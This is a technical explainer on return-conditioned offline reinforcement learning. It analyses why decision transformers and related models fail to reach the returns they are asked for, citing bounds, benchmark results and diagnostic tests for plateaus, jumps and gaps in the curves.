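In these examples the user can get the best choice by asking for less, but sometimes no request will produce it. Suppose one action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and another pays 1 with probability 0.1, both pay nothing otherwise, and only 10% of the recorded episodes contain the better action. Successes of the better action then make up 9% of the episodes (0.1 × 0.9), and so do successes of the worse action (0.9 × 0.1). A perfectly trained model asked for 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always taking the better action would average 0.9. Asked for 0, the model averages 0.11. Since 0 and 1 are the only returns in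 the data, its curve runs from 0.11 to 0.5.

Yang and colleagues tested this case with lookup tables built from 1,000 samples, varying the two probabilities. As the formula predicts, the return-conditioned policy never favored either action. A clone trained only on the successful episodes gave the same result.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the outcome the model is conditioned on and the quantity used to judge it. If the two agree, conditioning on success improves on the data, though sometimes only slightly. The arithmetic for a single choice shows why. Let p(a) be the probability that action a succeeds and m the average success rate in the data. A faultless model asked for success then succeeds at the rate

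$$\sum_a \beta(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{m}\,p(a) = m + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m}$$

where Var(p) is the variance of p(a) over the recorded actions. This rate is never below m, the rate of the clone. In the example it rises from 0.18 to 0.5. If the choice of action hardly affects the chance of success, the variance is close to zero and so is the improvement.

In the gamble, requesting a return of 10 doubles how often the model achieves it, from 5% of episodes to 10%, but lowers the average return from 3 to 1. A return sweep plots averages, so it shows only the drop in average return.

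### Three conditions and a bound

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far a faultless model can fall short of its target. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and episodes last H steps. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Return coverage.** From every start state, at least a share α of the recorded episodes earned the requested return.
- **Near-determinism.** For every state and action, the probability that the reward or the next state differs from one fixed outcome is at most ε. The start state may be random.
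- **Consistency.** The return-to-go falls at each step by exactly the reward received.

Under these conditions,

$$\text{target return} - \text{expected achieved return} \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

with the target averaged over start states if it differs between them. When ε is zero the bound is zero, which agrees with the deterministic argument above.

Where no recorded episode earned the requested return, the Bayes formula divides zero by zero, so the data doesn't determine the right behaviour and the curve shows how the network generalises. The recorded returns can stop well below the best return possible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task with H steps in which the share of episodes with a return above H/2 is at most 10^(−H/2). With 20 steps, that is at most one episode in ten billion. A curve can lie on the diagonal for every return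 in such a dataset and still end far below the best return possible.

They found a similar problem in a simulation where a point moves around a plane. The data came from a random walk, with a reward of 1 per step in the goal area and -1 per step in a larger ring around it. A walk that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than it gained in the goal area, so few or no episodes had a positive return. Neither of the two return-conditioned models they tested, one of them a decision transformer, learned to get a positive return. Return conditioning performed well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

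**What near-determinism means.** The ratio ε/α compares how often chance changes what happens with how often the requested return appears in the data. If a return is about as rare as a lucky accident, luck may account for most of the episodes that earned it. In the gamble, ε is 0.1. On the original scale of 0 to 10, the bound on the shortfall is 4 points for a request of 5 and 22 points for a request of 10. The actual shortfall for a request of 10 is 9 points. High returns are often rare, so the upper end of a curve is the first place to suspect luck.

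The bound is of little numerical use for long tasks. With 1,000 steps and α at 5%, it falls below the highest possible return only if ε is less than about 1 in 22,000. However, Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that it is tight up to constant factors for some problems. In one of these, the only available action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε, so a model asked for a return of 1 falls short by almost 1 on average, even though it has no choice to make.

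The standard run-time loop meets the consistency condition, but capping the return-to-go, as Srivastava and colleagues did, breaks it whenever the cap applies.

A second theorem, for limited data, adds an error term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. Yang and Zhang quote the combined result without the terms for randomness and coverage. Read literally, their version implies that enough data eliminates the gap in any environment, but the gamble is a counterexample.

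A little randomness in the environment need not ruin the curve. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) studies agents that keep training on episodes they collect themselves. It proves that their policies and values are continuous at deterministic environments, in a specific mathematical sense, after finitely many rounds of learning and in the limit. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 counterexample by Štrupl and others in which this kind of training diverges in a random environment, so the 2025 result limits the problem to environments some distance from deterministic.

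The bound supports the same conclusion for a fixed dataset. As ε shrinks, the possible shortfall disappears for any return whose share of the data stays constant. It can remain for a return that only luck can produce, because that return's share shrinks along with ε.

### Experiments in games of chance

Paster and colleagues compared target and achieved returns in three tasks where chance matters. The simplest has three actions, each making up a third of the data. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so a third of the recorded returns of 1 came from it. A faultless model asked for 1 should therefore average

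$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The trained decision transformer averaged −0.02 at its best target, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training seeds. This fits the prediction. If each evaluation used 100 episodes, as the paper's settings suggest, sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.26.

In the second task, the model plays Connect Four against an opponent that plays optimally except that it fails to use the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the data comes from a nearly optimal player, and half from one that only stacks pieces on the right, which wins if the opponent doesn't block. The third task is a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048 that gives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, and the highest possible value is 1 in all three tasks. CQL, or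 Conservative Q-Learning, is a widely used offline method that estimates the value of actions. ESPER is the remedy Paster and colleagues propose.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's Connect Four results are inconsistent. The text says the return-conditioned agent never averaged more than 0.2, but the table gives 0.80 for the decision transformer and 0.24 for a simpler network. A rough calculation supports the higher figure for a well-trained model. If the careful player always wins, and the stacking player wins 20% of its games and loses the rest, then one in six recorded wins comes from the stacking player, which averages −0.6. A perfectly trained model asked for a win would average about 0.73 (5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 0.6).

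In the game 2048, the return-conditioned agent performed about the same when trained on 5% of the data as on all 5 million steps, as one would expect if it was already close to the curve a perfectly trained model would give.

ESPER trains the usual model on different return labels. It learns to sort episodes into clusters so that an episode's cluster helps predict the agent's actions but not the environment's next state, and it labels each episode with the average return of its cluster. In the example with the safe 5, a correct clustering would separate the safe episodes, labelled 5, from the gambles, labelled 1. The model would then meet requests for 5 and 1 on average, and no episode would be labelled 10. A sweep on such a model should therefore take its range from the new labels. In the game 2048, ESPER could win anywhere from 30% to 80% of games depending on the request.

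Paster and colleagues also proved when a perfectly trained model can reliably achieve a goal. Given the history so far, knowing that an episode will meet the goal must not improve predictions of the environment's next state. An earlier version of the theorem allowed models without memory, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. The corrected version requires the model to see the whole history, although Paster and colleagues report that ESPER works well in practice without the whole history.

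Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't handle random rewards and can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average return. Their method replaces the target return with a learned code for the future of an episode. A training penalty removes information about the environment's randomness from the code but allows information about the agent's actions. A second network predicts the average return for each code. At run time, the method samples many codes and uses the one with the highest predicted return.

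Predicted and achieved average returns provably agree if the data matches the environment, training is exact and the code contains none of that randomness. The user never enters a return, so a sweep of this model would have to plot achieved returns against predicted ones.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with a decision transformer in FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, varying the slipperiness and the share of random actions in the data. With 30% random actions, the decision transformer did about as well as their method. With 50%, their method was ahead at every level of slipperiness, and with 70%, the decision transformer was hardly better than behaviour cloning. Their method also generally did better on simulated robots with added noise. They gave the decision transformer one fixed target return in each task, such as 1 in FrozenLake and 6,000 in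 HalfCheetah, so these results don't show the rest of its curve.

### Joining fragments of different episodes

A dataset may contain one episode with a good beginning and another with a good ending. Many offline methods can combine the two, which researchers call stitching. A return-conditioned model won't necessarily do this, even with unlimited data and no randomness.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a two-step task. Some recorded episodes start in state A, and half of these pass through state B, where they take a bad action and earn 0. Other episodes start elsewhere and take the good action at B, which earns 1. The data covers each step of a path from A through B that earns 1, but no episode from A earned more than 0. A request for 1 from A therefore has no support in the data. If the request is 0, the perfectly trained model copies the bad action at B, because the return-to-go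 there is still 0.

In a deterministic environment, a model that sees only the current state can switch from one recorded episode to another only where both have the same return-to-go, so the total return still matches the user's request. The supported part of its curve ends at the best return recorded from the start state. If the model achieves more, it has generalised beyond its data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two datasets for the moving point to test whether networks generalise in this way. In the easier one, some episodes went up from the start area, and others began on the left and continued to the goal. A simple network that was given only the current state joined the two kinds of episode. The decision transformer failed completely, because every history in the training data that began in the start area continued to the top of the board.

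The harder dataset added episodes that went right from the start, and the simple network failed too. It had apparently succeeded earlier by following the most common action until it reached states where the data led to the goal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching either.

### Estimating the expected curve

The tester can estimate the curve of a faultless model before judging the real one.

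1. **Test for chance.** Replay some recorded action sequences in the simulator from their original start states. If every replay reproduces the recorded return, the environment is probably deterministic. The expected curve is then the diagonal, up to the best return recorded from each start state.
2. **Build the exact policy if the task is small.** For each state and return-to-go, count how often the data contains each action. Use these frequencies as a policy in the simulator, with the usual subtraction of rewards, and run it at the same targets as the real model.
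3. **Use the data alone if there is no simulator.** For a task with one decision, take the episodes that earned the target return. Replace each one's return with the average of all episodes that had the same start state and action, then average the results. In the gamble, this turns the recorded 10s into 1s.
4. **Approximate the curve for larger tasks.** With a simulator, replay the episodes whose returns were close to each target and average the new returns. A fixed action sequence can't react to chance events, so this may underestimate a model that can. Without a simulator, the tester can fit a model of the environment that includes its randomness and run the policy in that.

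Rare returns make the estimate uncertain. The tester can gauge this uncertainty by resampling the recorded episodes with replacement and recomputing the curve for each new dataset. Training the same network on the gamble with the same code also helps. If the resulting curve isn't close to 1, 5 and 1, the code or the training probably has a fault.

The plot should show the expected curve as well as the diagonal. At each target, the tester can then split the miss into two parts:

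$$\text{achieved} - \text{target} = (\text{achieved} - \text{expected}) + (\text{expected} - \text{target})$$

The first bracket measures how far the model departs from an exact fit, and the second depends on the environment and the data. If a model trained on the gamble achieves 5 when asked for 10, the brackets are +4 and −9. The user gets a higher return than a perfectly trained model would give, but the model has not reproduced the link in its data between a return of 10 and gambling.

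## Flat stretches: when changing the request changes nothing

A plateau is a stretch of the achieved-return curve where the target return rises and the achieved return stays about the same. Some plateaus are harmless, such as one where the target exceeds the return of the best episode in the data. Others mean that the model did not learn to follow requests even though it had enough data to do so. The two kinds can look identical on the plot, so the tester needs other evidence to tell them apart.

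The tester should first confirm that the plateau is real. A slope fitted across several targets should be close to zero, with a standard error small enough to rule out a useful response to the request. The tester should also check in the log that the number entering the network changed from target to target, because clipping or rounding the input would flatten any model's curve.

### A ceiling on learned behaviour

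The simplest cause of a flat stretch is that the model has reached the best behaviour it learned. In that case, the curve rises at low and middle targets and levels off at high ones.

The tester should compare the plateau with the best return recorded from the same start states and with the score of a clone trained on the best 10% of episodes. A plateau close to the best recorded return means that the model has reached the limit of its data. If the clone scores clearly higher than the plateau, the data contained better behaviour that a network could learn but the return-conditioned model didn't. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the decision transformer of Chen and colleagues scored about 4 points below such a clone, so its ceiling was probably a little below what the data allowed.

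### Returns concentrated in a narrow band

In the medium datasets, most episodes have similar returns. The training loss averages over all examples, so the few episodes with unusual returns hardly affect it. A network that predicts the same action whatever return is requested therefore has only a slightly higher loss than one that uses the request.

Tanaka and colleagues blame such skewed returns for the poor tracking on Ant's and HalfCheetah's medium data, where the decision transformer's average errors were 37.3 and 36.9. A model that achieved about 80 on their scale whatever the request would have an error of 36.7. That constant return would fit a dataset in which most episodes are near the top of the range and a few bad ones extend the range downwards. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where returns vary much more, the same kind of network tracked its targets much better, so it can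 learn to use the return input for this robot.

Part of the contrast comes from scaling each dataset to its own range. An error of 37, meaning 37% of the range, is 185 points if the range is 500 points wide and 1,850 points if it is 5,000 wide. A plateau on narrow data may matter less to a user than its error suggests, so the tester should check it in raw units.

Concentrated data should produce a plateau at the level where the histogram of training returns is highest. To test for this cause, the tester can retrain the model, sampling equally often from each band of returns. If the new curve has a slope, concentration was at least part of the problem. If it stays flat, the rare episodes may be too few to learn from, or the plateau has another cause.

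### A return input that the network hardly uses

Tanaka and colleagues describe the decision transformer's achieved return on Ant's medium-replay data as constant whatever the target, even though the returns in that data are diverse. The achieved return can be only roughly constant, because the model's average error was 23.2 and a perfectly flat curve over their seven targets would have an error of at least 28.6. A straight line would need a slope of at least about 0.2 to reduce the error to 23.2.

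The near-linear fall in the model's return-to-go, described earlier, is not a sign of trouble by itself, since a model that picked the right steady pace would produce a straight line ending at zero. But this model's line continued far below zero at every target, which would mean it overshot them all. A nearly flat curve can't overshoot every target in the range with an average error of 23.2. The plot may cover mostly lower targets, or its later steps may average only the episodes that lasted that long.

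To explain the weak response, Tanaka and colleagues examined the network's attention weights. In a transformer's attention layer, each item in the sequence collects information from the items it can see:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here v_j is a vector computed from item j, and the weights α_ij are positive and sum to 1. The network predicts its action from the current state's item, so Tanaka and colleagues averaged that item's first-layer attention weights over whole episodes. Most of the weight was on states and little on returns-to-go. Because the weights sum to 1, weight on states leaves less for returns, and they conclude that the information about the target is almost lost.

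Attention weights alone are weak evidence that a model ignores the requested return. A weight is only one factor in the product α_ij v_j, so a return token with a weight of 0.02 contributes as much as a state token with a weight of 0.4 if its value vector v_j is 20 times as long. Information about the return can also reach the current state's token through later layers.

In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) give a further reason for doubt. They too found lower attention weights on returns, in a decision transformer trained on Hopper's medium data. The model spread its attention over all 20 time steps, although in these tasks the next state depends only on the current state and action. When they trained the attention weights directly as free parameters, the weights concentrated on recent steps and the score rose well above the original model's. They conclude that the broad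 spread was an artefact of how attention computes its weights. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Lawson and Qureshi, in which replacing the attention parameters learned for one robot with those learned for another hardly lowered performance.

Their own model, Decision ConvFormer, has no attention. It mixes information with fixed filters that cover the six most recent items, or two time steps, with separate filters for returns, states and actions. If competition for attention were the main reason for poor tracking, this model should do much better than the decision transformer. But on Ant's medium-replay data, Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 21.5 for Decision ConvFormer and 23.2 for the decision transformer. Over all 12 robot datasets, the averages were 17.8 and 19.5. The comparison doesn't show whether the network uses its return input, because the filters could also have learned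 to give returns little influence. It does suggest that if the network fails to use that input, attention isn't the main reason.

A more direct test needs no simulator. The tester takes N recorded contexts c_i, adds the same amount Δ to every return-to-go in each, and measures how far the predicted action moves:

$$D(\Delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\hat{a}(c_i + \Delta) - \hat{a}(c_i)\right\|$$

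For comparison, the tester can measure how much the recorded actions in good and bad episodes differ in similar states. If D is much smaller than that difference even for large Δ, the network hardly uses the return input, whatever its attention weights are.

This test can shift every return-to-go in the context by the same amount, as Yang and Zhang do when they alter returns during training. The difference between neighbouring returns-to-go is the reward received between them, so changing only the newest one would look like a large reward or penalty that never happened.

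### A history that reveals the policy

Recent states and actions can make the return input redundant. Suppose half the recorded episodes come from a slow runner and half from a fast one. Early in an episode, a high return-to-go identifies the fast runner, but so do its most recent strides. The two clues agree throughout the training data, so the loss doesn't favor either one. They can disagree at run time, when the user asks for a high return and the robot has started slowly.

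A short history can be enough to identify the policy that produced it. If each action is twice as likely under the fast policy as under the slow one, five such actions give odds of 32 to 1 in favor of the fast policy, and 20 give about a million to 1. In the Bayes formula for a faultless model, the requested return g affects the choice of action through the ratio P(g|s,a)/P(g|s), where s includes the history. Once the history has identified the policy, and with it the likely return, the next action hardly changes the probability of that return. The ratio is then close to 1, so the model copies the recorded actions.

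In a deterministic environment, a perfect model can still achieve the requested return, but a real network may start by blending the recorded policies. If that blend always leads into the same gait, the history keeps the model in that gait whatever return the user requested.

Chen and colleagues found indirect evidence for this in their Atari games. They retrained the decision transformer with a context of one time step, which gave it the current return-to-go and state but no history. Their behaviour-cloning control received history but no returns. The table gives normalised scores.

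| Game | Return and history | History only (behaviour cloning) | Return only (context of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Removing the history lowered the score more than removing the return in every game, although the Qbert differences are well within the spread between training runs. The drop from removing the history is surprising because each Atari state already stacked several frames, which is usually enough for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model of many policies uses the history to identify which policy produced the actions, and that this helps it learn.

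The experiment doesn't test that hypothesis directly, because it used one high target per game rather than a sweep. It shows how much history contributes to the score, but not whether the model relies on history instead of the requested return. The extra context could also contain useful information about the game that is unrelated to identifying a policy.

Swapping histories would be a more direct test. The tester replays a weak recorded episode for at least 20 steps, then lets the model take over from that state with a high return-to-go, and repeats the test with a strong episode and a low return-to-go. If the model continues at the recorded episode's pace regardless of the requested return, the history is overriding the request. The state at the handover must allow a change of pace, since a robot that is already falling can't do better whatever return is requested.

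Another test is to shorten the context, preferably by retraining, because a short context in the middle of an episode may be an unusual input for the original model. The tester should look for a steeper slope, even if the scores are lower. Scores will probably fall either way, as they did in Atari and when Kim and colleagues shortened the decision transformer's context.

### Training that follows a value estimate

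Some newer models add a critic, a second network that estimates the value Q(s, a), which is the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Two of them are QT, the Q-value regularised transformer, and QCS, which adds a critic's guidance to conditional supervised learning. Yang and Zhang write QT's loss for a requested return R as

$$\left\|\pi(s,R) - a\right\|^2 - \eta\, Q(s, \pi(s,R))$$

The first term keeps the predicted action π(s,R) close to the recorded action a. The second term, weighted by η, rewards actions with a high estimated value, even if the user asked for a low return.

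A simple case shows how this can flatten a curve. Let the action be a single number and let its value fall off quadratically from the best action a*, so that Q = −c(a − a*)². If the recorded action for request R is a_R, the loss is lowest at

$$\pi(R) = \frac{a_R + \eta c\, a^*}{1 + \eta c}$$

With ηc = 3, every action moves three quarters of the way towards the best one, so the differences between actions for different requests shrink to a quarter of their recorded size. If the recorded action was 0 for a low request and 1 for a high request, and 1 was also the best action, the model would output 0.75 and 1. The achieved return therefore plateaus at a high level, and low requests overshoot their targets.

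In Yang and Zhang's sweeps, the mean root mean squared error was 34.22 for QT and 32.81 for QCS, against 21.39 for the decision transformer. Both value-guided models had larger errors than the best possible model that achieves the same return at every request, whose error would be about 28.9. QT's largest error, 63.71, came on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, where its reported top score is 112.6. A model that achieved 107 at every request from 0 to 100 would have about the same error.

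Both models had higher errors than the decision transformer on all six Hopper and Walker2d datasets. The HalfCheetah results are weaker evidence that a critic causes the plateau. On the medium and medium-replay data, all three models had errors close to that of a flat line, so a critic is very unlikely to have caused the plateau there. Retraining a model without its value term would directly test whether that term is the cause.

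### Changing the request in mid-episode

One test helps with all five causes. The tester runs an episode to some step, saves the simulator's state, and continues from it several times with different amounts added to the returns-to-go in the context. The continuations share a past, so a difference in reward per step can only come from the request or from randomness in the environment. Repeating the test early and late in the episode shows whether the request's effect fades as history builds up.

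| Cause | Level of the plateau | Effect of changing the request in mid-episode | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ceiling | Near the best learned behaviour, at high targets only | Lower requests slow the model, higher ones change nothing | Compare with the best recorded return and a clone of the best 10% |
| Concentrated returns | Where the training returns cluster | Little at any step | Retrain with rebalanced sampling |
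| Unused return input | Often near the behaviour-cloning line | None at any step | Shift the returns in recorded contexts and compare actions |
| Revealing history | Near the level of one recorded policy | Some early, little later | Swap histories or shorten the context |
| Value-guided training | High, usually above the behaviour-cloning line | Little, and rewards stay high | Retrain without the value term |

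These are expectations rather than measured results, and the causes can occur together. Training data with concentrated returns can produce a network that hardly uses its return input, so finding an unused input doesn't rule out a problem with the data. The comparison with behaviour cloning is also only suggestive. A plateau at the clone's return fits a model that ignores the requested return, but if nearly all the data has the same return, the clone and the ceiling will be at that level too.

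### Giving the return its own pathway

Repairing the model can help locate the fault. If a modified network trained on the same data learns to follow requests, the data probably contained the information needed to do so. RADT, by Tanaka and colleagues, is useful for this because it keeps the decision transformer's imitation loss and changes only the architecture. It processes states and actions with ordinary attention, without the returns, and then adds the returns through two pathways.

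The Sequence Return Aligner, or SeqRA, is an attention layer in which states and actions can collect information only from returns-to-go. All of its weight therefore goes to returns. For each state or action item x_i, it produces a summary z_i and adds it back with a learned scale:

$$x_i' = (1 + \lambda_i) \otimes z_i + x_i, \qquad \lambda_i = W[z_i; x_i] + b$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplication entry by entry. W and b start at zero, so training begins with plain addition.

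The Stepwise Return Aligner, or StepRA, uses only the return-to-go r_j from the same time step. Two small networks turn it into a scale γ_j and a shift β_j, which then change the normalised state or action:

$$x_j' = (1 + \gamma_j) \otimes \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x_j) + \beta_j$$

Tanaka and colleagues removed these parts in turn. The table gives the tracking error divided by the decision transformer's, so 0.25 means a quarter of the decision transformer's error. The robot results are for medium-replay data.

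| Task | Both pathways | StepRA only | SeqRA only | SeqRA without learned scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Hopper | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Walker2d | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Pong | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Qbert | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Seaquest | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

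In the robot tasks, most of the improvement comes from the current return-to-go alone. This fits the argument in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that in theory only the most recent return-to-go affects the prediction, and that feeding in the whole series can make the model worse. But in Pong and Seaquest, StepRA, which uses only the current return-to-go, hardly helped by itself. Tanaka and colleagues think SeqRA, which uses the series, is better suited to games where rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. The series also contains the past rewards, which may reveal events that the states don't show.

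The column without learned scaling shows that reserving attention for returns isn't enough, since it reduced the robots' errors by only 1% to 26%. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, by the same Peking University group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports that ordinary attention from states to returns also performed poorly in its model, and attributes this to the small amount of information in a series of single numbers. Its best locomotion results came from scaling and shifting, much as StepRA does. The models were judged by top scores, so this supports the choice of pathway but doesn't measure tracking.

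RADT cut the error on Ant's medium-replay data from 23.2 to 3.5, so the data must have contained a learnable link between returns and actions that the original network missed. This result doesn't show whether the cause was an unused input or a revealing history, because a stronger return pathway should help with both. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the error only fell from 36.9 to 36.3, which supports the explanation that its returns are too concentrated.

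### Penalising requests that come out in the wrong order

Q-ALIGN DT, the model of Yang and Zhang, adds a critic but uses it differently from QT. Each training step works as follows.

1. Predict actions for a recorded stretch of an episode.
2. Draw a random amount δ, add it to every return-to-go in the stretch, and predict the actions again.
3. Estimate the value of both sets of actions with the critic.
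4. If a higher request led to a lower-valued action, or a lower request to a higher-valued one, add the difference in value to the loss. Otherwise add nothing.

Training keeps the ordinary imitation loss and adds the penalty, scaled by a weight. For the robots, δ has a standard deviation of 10,000 or 15,000 raw points, more than three times Hopper's return range, so much of the training compares how the model responds to requests far outside the data.

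The penalty is zero once the actions are in the right order, whereas QT's value term continues to influence training. Yang and Zhang also tried a version that kept widening the gap between correctly ordered actions. With that version, the top score on the medium data fell from 102.5 to 42.9 for Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 for Walker2d.

Correct order doesn't guarantee that the achieved return equals the target, but updating the return-to-go at run time probably helps. The return-to-go falls as the model collects reward, which moves the model towards lower-valued actions, so it collects reward more slowly as it nears the target.

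The critic learns alongside the model. Its training target uses the action that the model would choose next if the returns-to-go were 500 to 10,000 points higher, so that the critic learns about behaviour better than the average in the data. When Yang and Zhang froze the critic after pretraining, the error on the medium datasets rose from 9.19 to 28.04, mainly because of the early falls at low requests described above.

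Q-ALIGN DT also applies a small convolution filter inside its attention layers, so it tests the filter and the penalty separately. The decision transformer's error, averaged over nine datasets, was 21.4. The filter alone reduced it to 19.3, the penalty alone to 12.8, and both together to 9.1. In the main comparison, the full model's mean error was 9.01, less than a third of the error of either QT or QCS.

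### When the repair adds behaviour

When RADT removes a plateau, it is fairly safe to infer that the plateau came from the original model and not from the data, because RADT learns only by imitation. The inference is less safe for a model trained with a critic, which can teach the model to do things that no recorded episode did. The top scores on medium-replay data suggest that this happened. All figures below are on the D4RL scale. The decision transformer's are from Chen and colleagues, and the other models' are from Yang and Zhang.

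| Robot | Best recorded episode | DT | RADT | QT | QCS | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.4 | 36.6 | 41.3 | 48.9 | 54.1 | 57.1 |
| Hopper | 98.7 | 82.7 | 95.7 | 102.0 | 100.4 | 102.2 |
| Walker2d | 90.0 | 66.6 | 75.9 | 98.5 | 94.1 | 101.3 |

All three models with a critic scored above the best recorded episode on every robot, and the two without a critic stayed below it. Copies of the data differ somewhat and the Hopper margins are small, but on HalfCheetah, Q-ALIGN DT averaged about 6,800 raw points, compared with 4,985 for the best recorded episode.

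HalfCheetah's medium data shows the problem more clearly. Its episodes come from one policy, and a clone of that policy scores 43.1. Q-ALIGN DT reaches 65.3, with a tracking error of 12.36 over requests from 0 to 100. A model that met every request up to 65.3 and then levelled off would have an error of 11.8, so Q-ALIGN DT must follow requests closely over most of the range below 65.3. The data probably contains few episodes scoring 15 and none scoring 60, yet Q-ALIGN DT produces both on request. With the penalty's weight set to zero, its top score was only 42.8. An auditor who assumed that the full model's curve reflected the data would attribute behaviour to the data that came from the critic.

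New behaviour in this sense can still consist of recorded actions in a new order. Yang and Zhang prove that with exact training and a large enough increase in the return-to-go, their critic converges to the value of the best policy that uses only recorded actions. This guarantee does not extend to trained networks. The tester can compare each action and each episode with its nearest recorded match. Close matches for the actions but not for the episodes would suggest that the model had recombined recorded actions.

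Before attributing a plateau to the first model, the tester should repeat the repair without a critic, either by giving the return a separate pathway or by rebalancing the data. If the critic-free model's achieved return also rises with the requested return within the recorded range, the data is probably not the cause. If this happens only in the model with a critic, the data may never have contained the missing behaviour.

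A failed repair doesn't prove that the data is at fault either. The correlation between the critic's estimates and the achieved returns was 0.94 on Hopper's medium data but 0.36 and 0.26 on two maze tasks that give reward only at the goal. A critic that ranks actions so poorly can't reliably correct the order of a model's responses, even if the data contains everything the model needs.

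## Jumps, dips and the ends of the range

An achieved-return curve can also jump between neighbouring targets, dip where it should rise, or become erratic near the lowest and highest returns. Sampling noise explains some of these irregularities. The tester can usually find the cause of the rest by looking at individual episodes and the distribution of recorded returns.

### Averages that hide two behaviours

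Suppose a model asked for 50 scores 20 in half of its episodes and 80 in the other half. Its average is 50, so the point lies on the diagonal, although every episode missed the request by 30. A whole stretch of the diagonal can arise this way. If the share of episodes scoring 80 at target g is

$$p(g) = \frac{g - 20}{60}$$

then the average equals the target everywhere between 20 and 80, and the model still has only two behaviours.

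Plotting each episode's achieved return against its target shows whether a model follows its requests or switches between two behaviours. If the model follows its requests, the dots form one band along the diagonal. If it switches between two behaviours, they form two horizontal bands, and the upper band gets denser as the target rises.

Having two behaviours also makes the average noisy. At a target of 50 the standard deviation is 30, so an average of 30 episodes has a standard error of 5.5. The measured averages at two neighbouring targets will typically differ by about 8 points even if the true averages are the same, and the curve will look erratic even though neither behaviour has changed. Rare behaviours are also easy to miss in small batches. One that occurs in 10% of episodes will be absent from 35% of 10-episode batches and 4% of 30-episode batches.

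If the model and simulator are both deterministic, the start state determines the behaviour at each target. Colouring the dots by start state shows whether each start state switches behaviour at its own target. A smooth average can come from many sudden switches at slightly different targets.

Averages over training seeds can hide the same kind of split. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) reports an average score of 99.8 with a spread of 21.3 for ten decision transformers trained on Walker2d's medium-expert data. Nine models scoring 107 and one scoring 35 would give roughly these figures. Other combinations would too, but quite possibly none of the ten scored close to 100.

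### Gaps in the recorded returns

The medium-expert datasets have two clusters of returns with few episodes between them. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) swept the requested return for a model trained on the Walker2d version. RvS stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. The model is a feedforward network with no memory that takes the current state and the average reward requested per remaining step as inputs.

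The achieved returns matched one cluster or the other and never fell between them. Raising the target from 100 to 110 raised the score from about 70 to about 105. Emmons and colleagues used five training seeds and 200 evaluation episodes for each task, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

The training loss hardly constrains a network inside such a gap. The network may switch from one recorded behaviour to the other, which produces a jump. It may also blend their actions, which can produce a dip because joint torques halfway between two gaits can make a robot stumble. *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that implicit models, which score candidate actions and pick the best, interpolate and handle sudden changes better than models that output an action directly. That comparison used an environment with simple linear dynamics, so it may not carry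 over to walking robots.

The decision transformer doesn't seem limited to the two clusters on Walker2d. A model that could score only 70 or 105 would have a root mean squared error of at least 34 over targets from 0 to 100, wherever it switched between the two scores. Yang and Zhang measured 18.9 for the decision transformer on the same kind of data, so it must often have scored well below 70 at low targets, though we can't tell from an average whether it walked slowly or fell.

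Another of their experiments shows the effect of a gap more directly. They ran models trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data in a task that penalises any difference from a target speed. The medium policy earns about 5 points per step and the expert about 11, mostly for forward speed, so target speeds of 7 to 9 fall between the two clusters. The table shows the average penalty per step in each model's best 1,000-step episode, including a penalty for effort.

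| Target speed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| RADT | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

All three models did worst at 8 or 9. The decision transformer's penalty more than tripled between 6 and 7, as expected if it switched from the slow gait to the fast one. Q-ALIGN DT had the smallest rise, but its critic didn't remove the gap.

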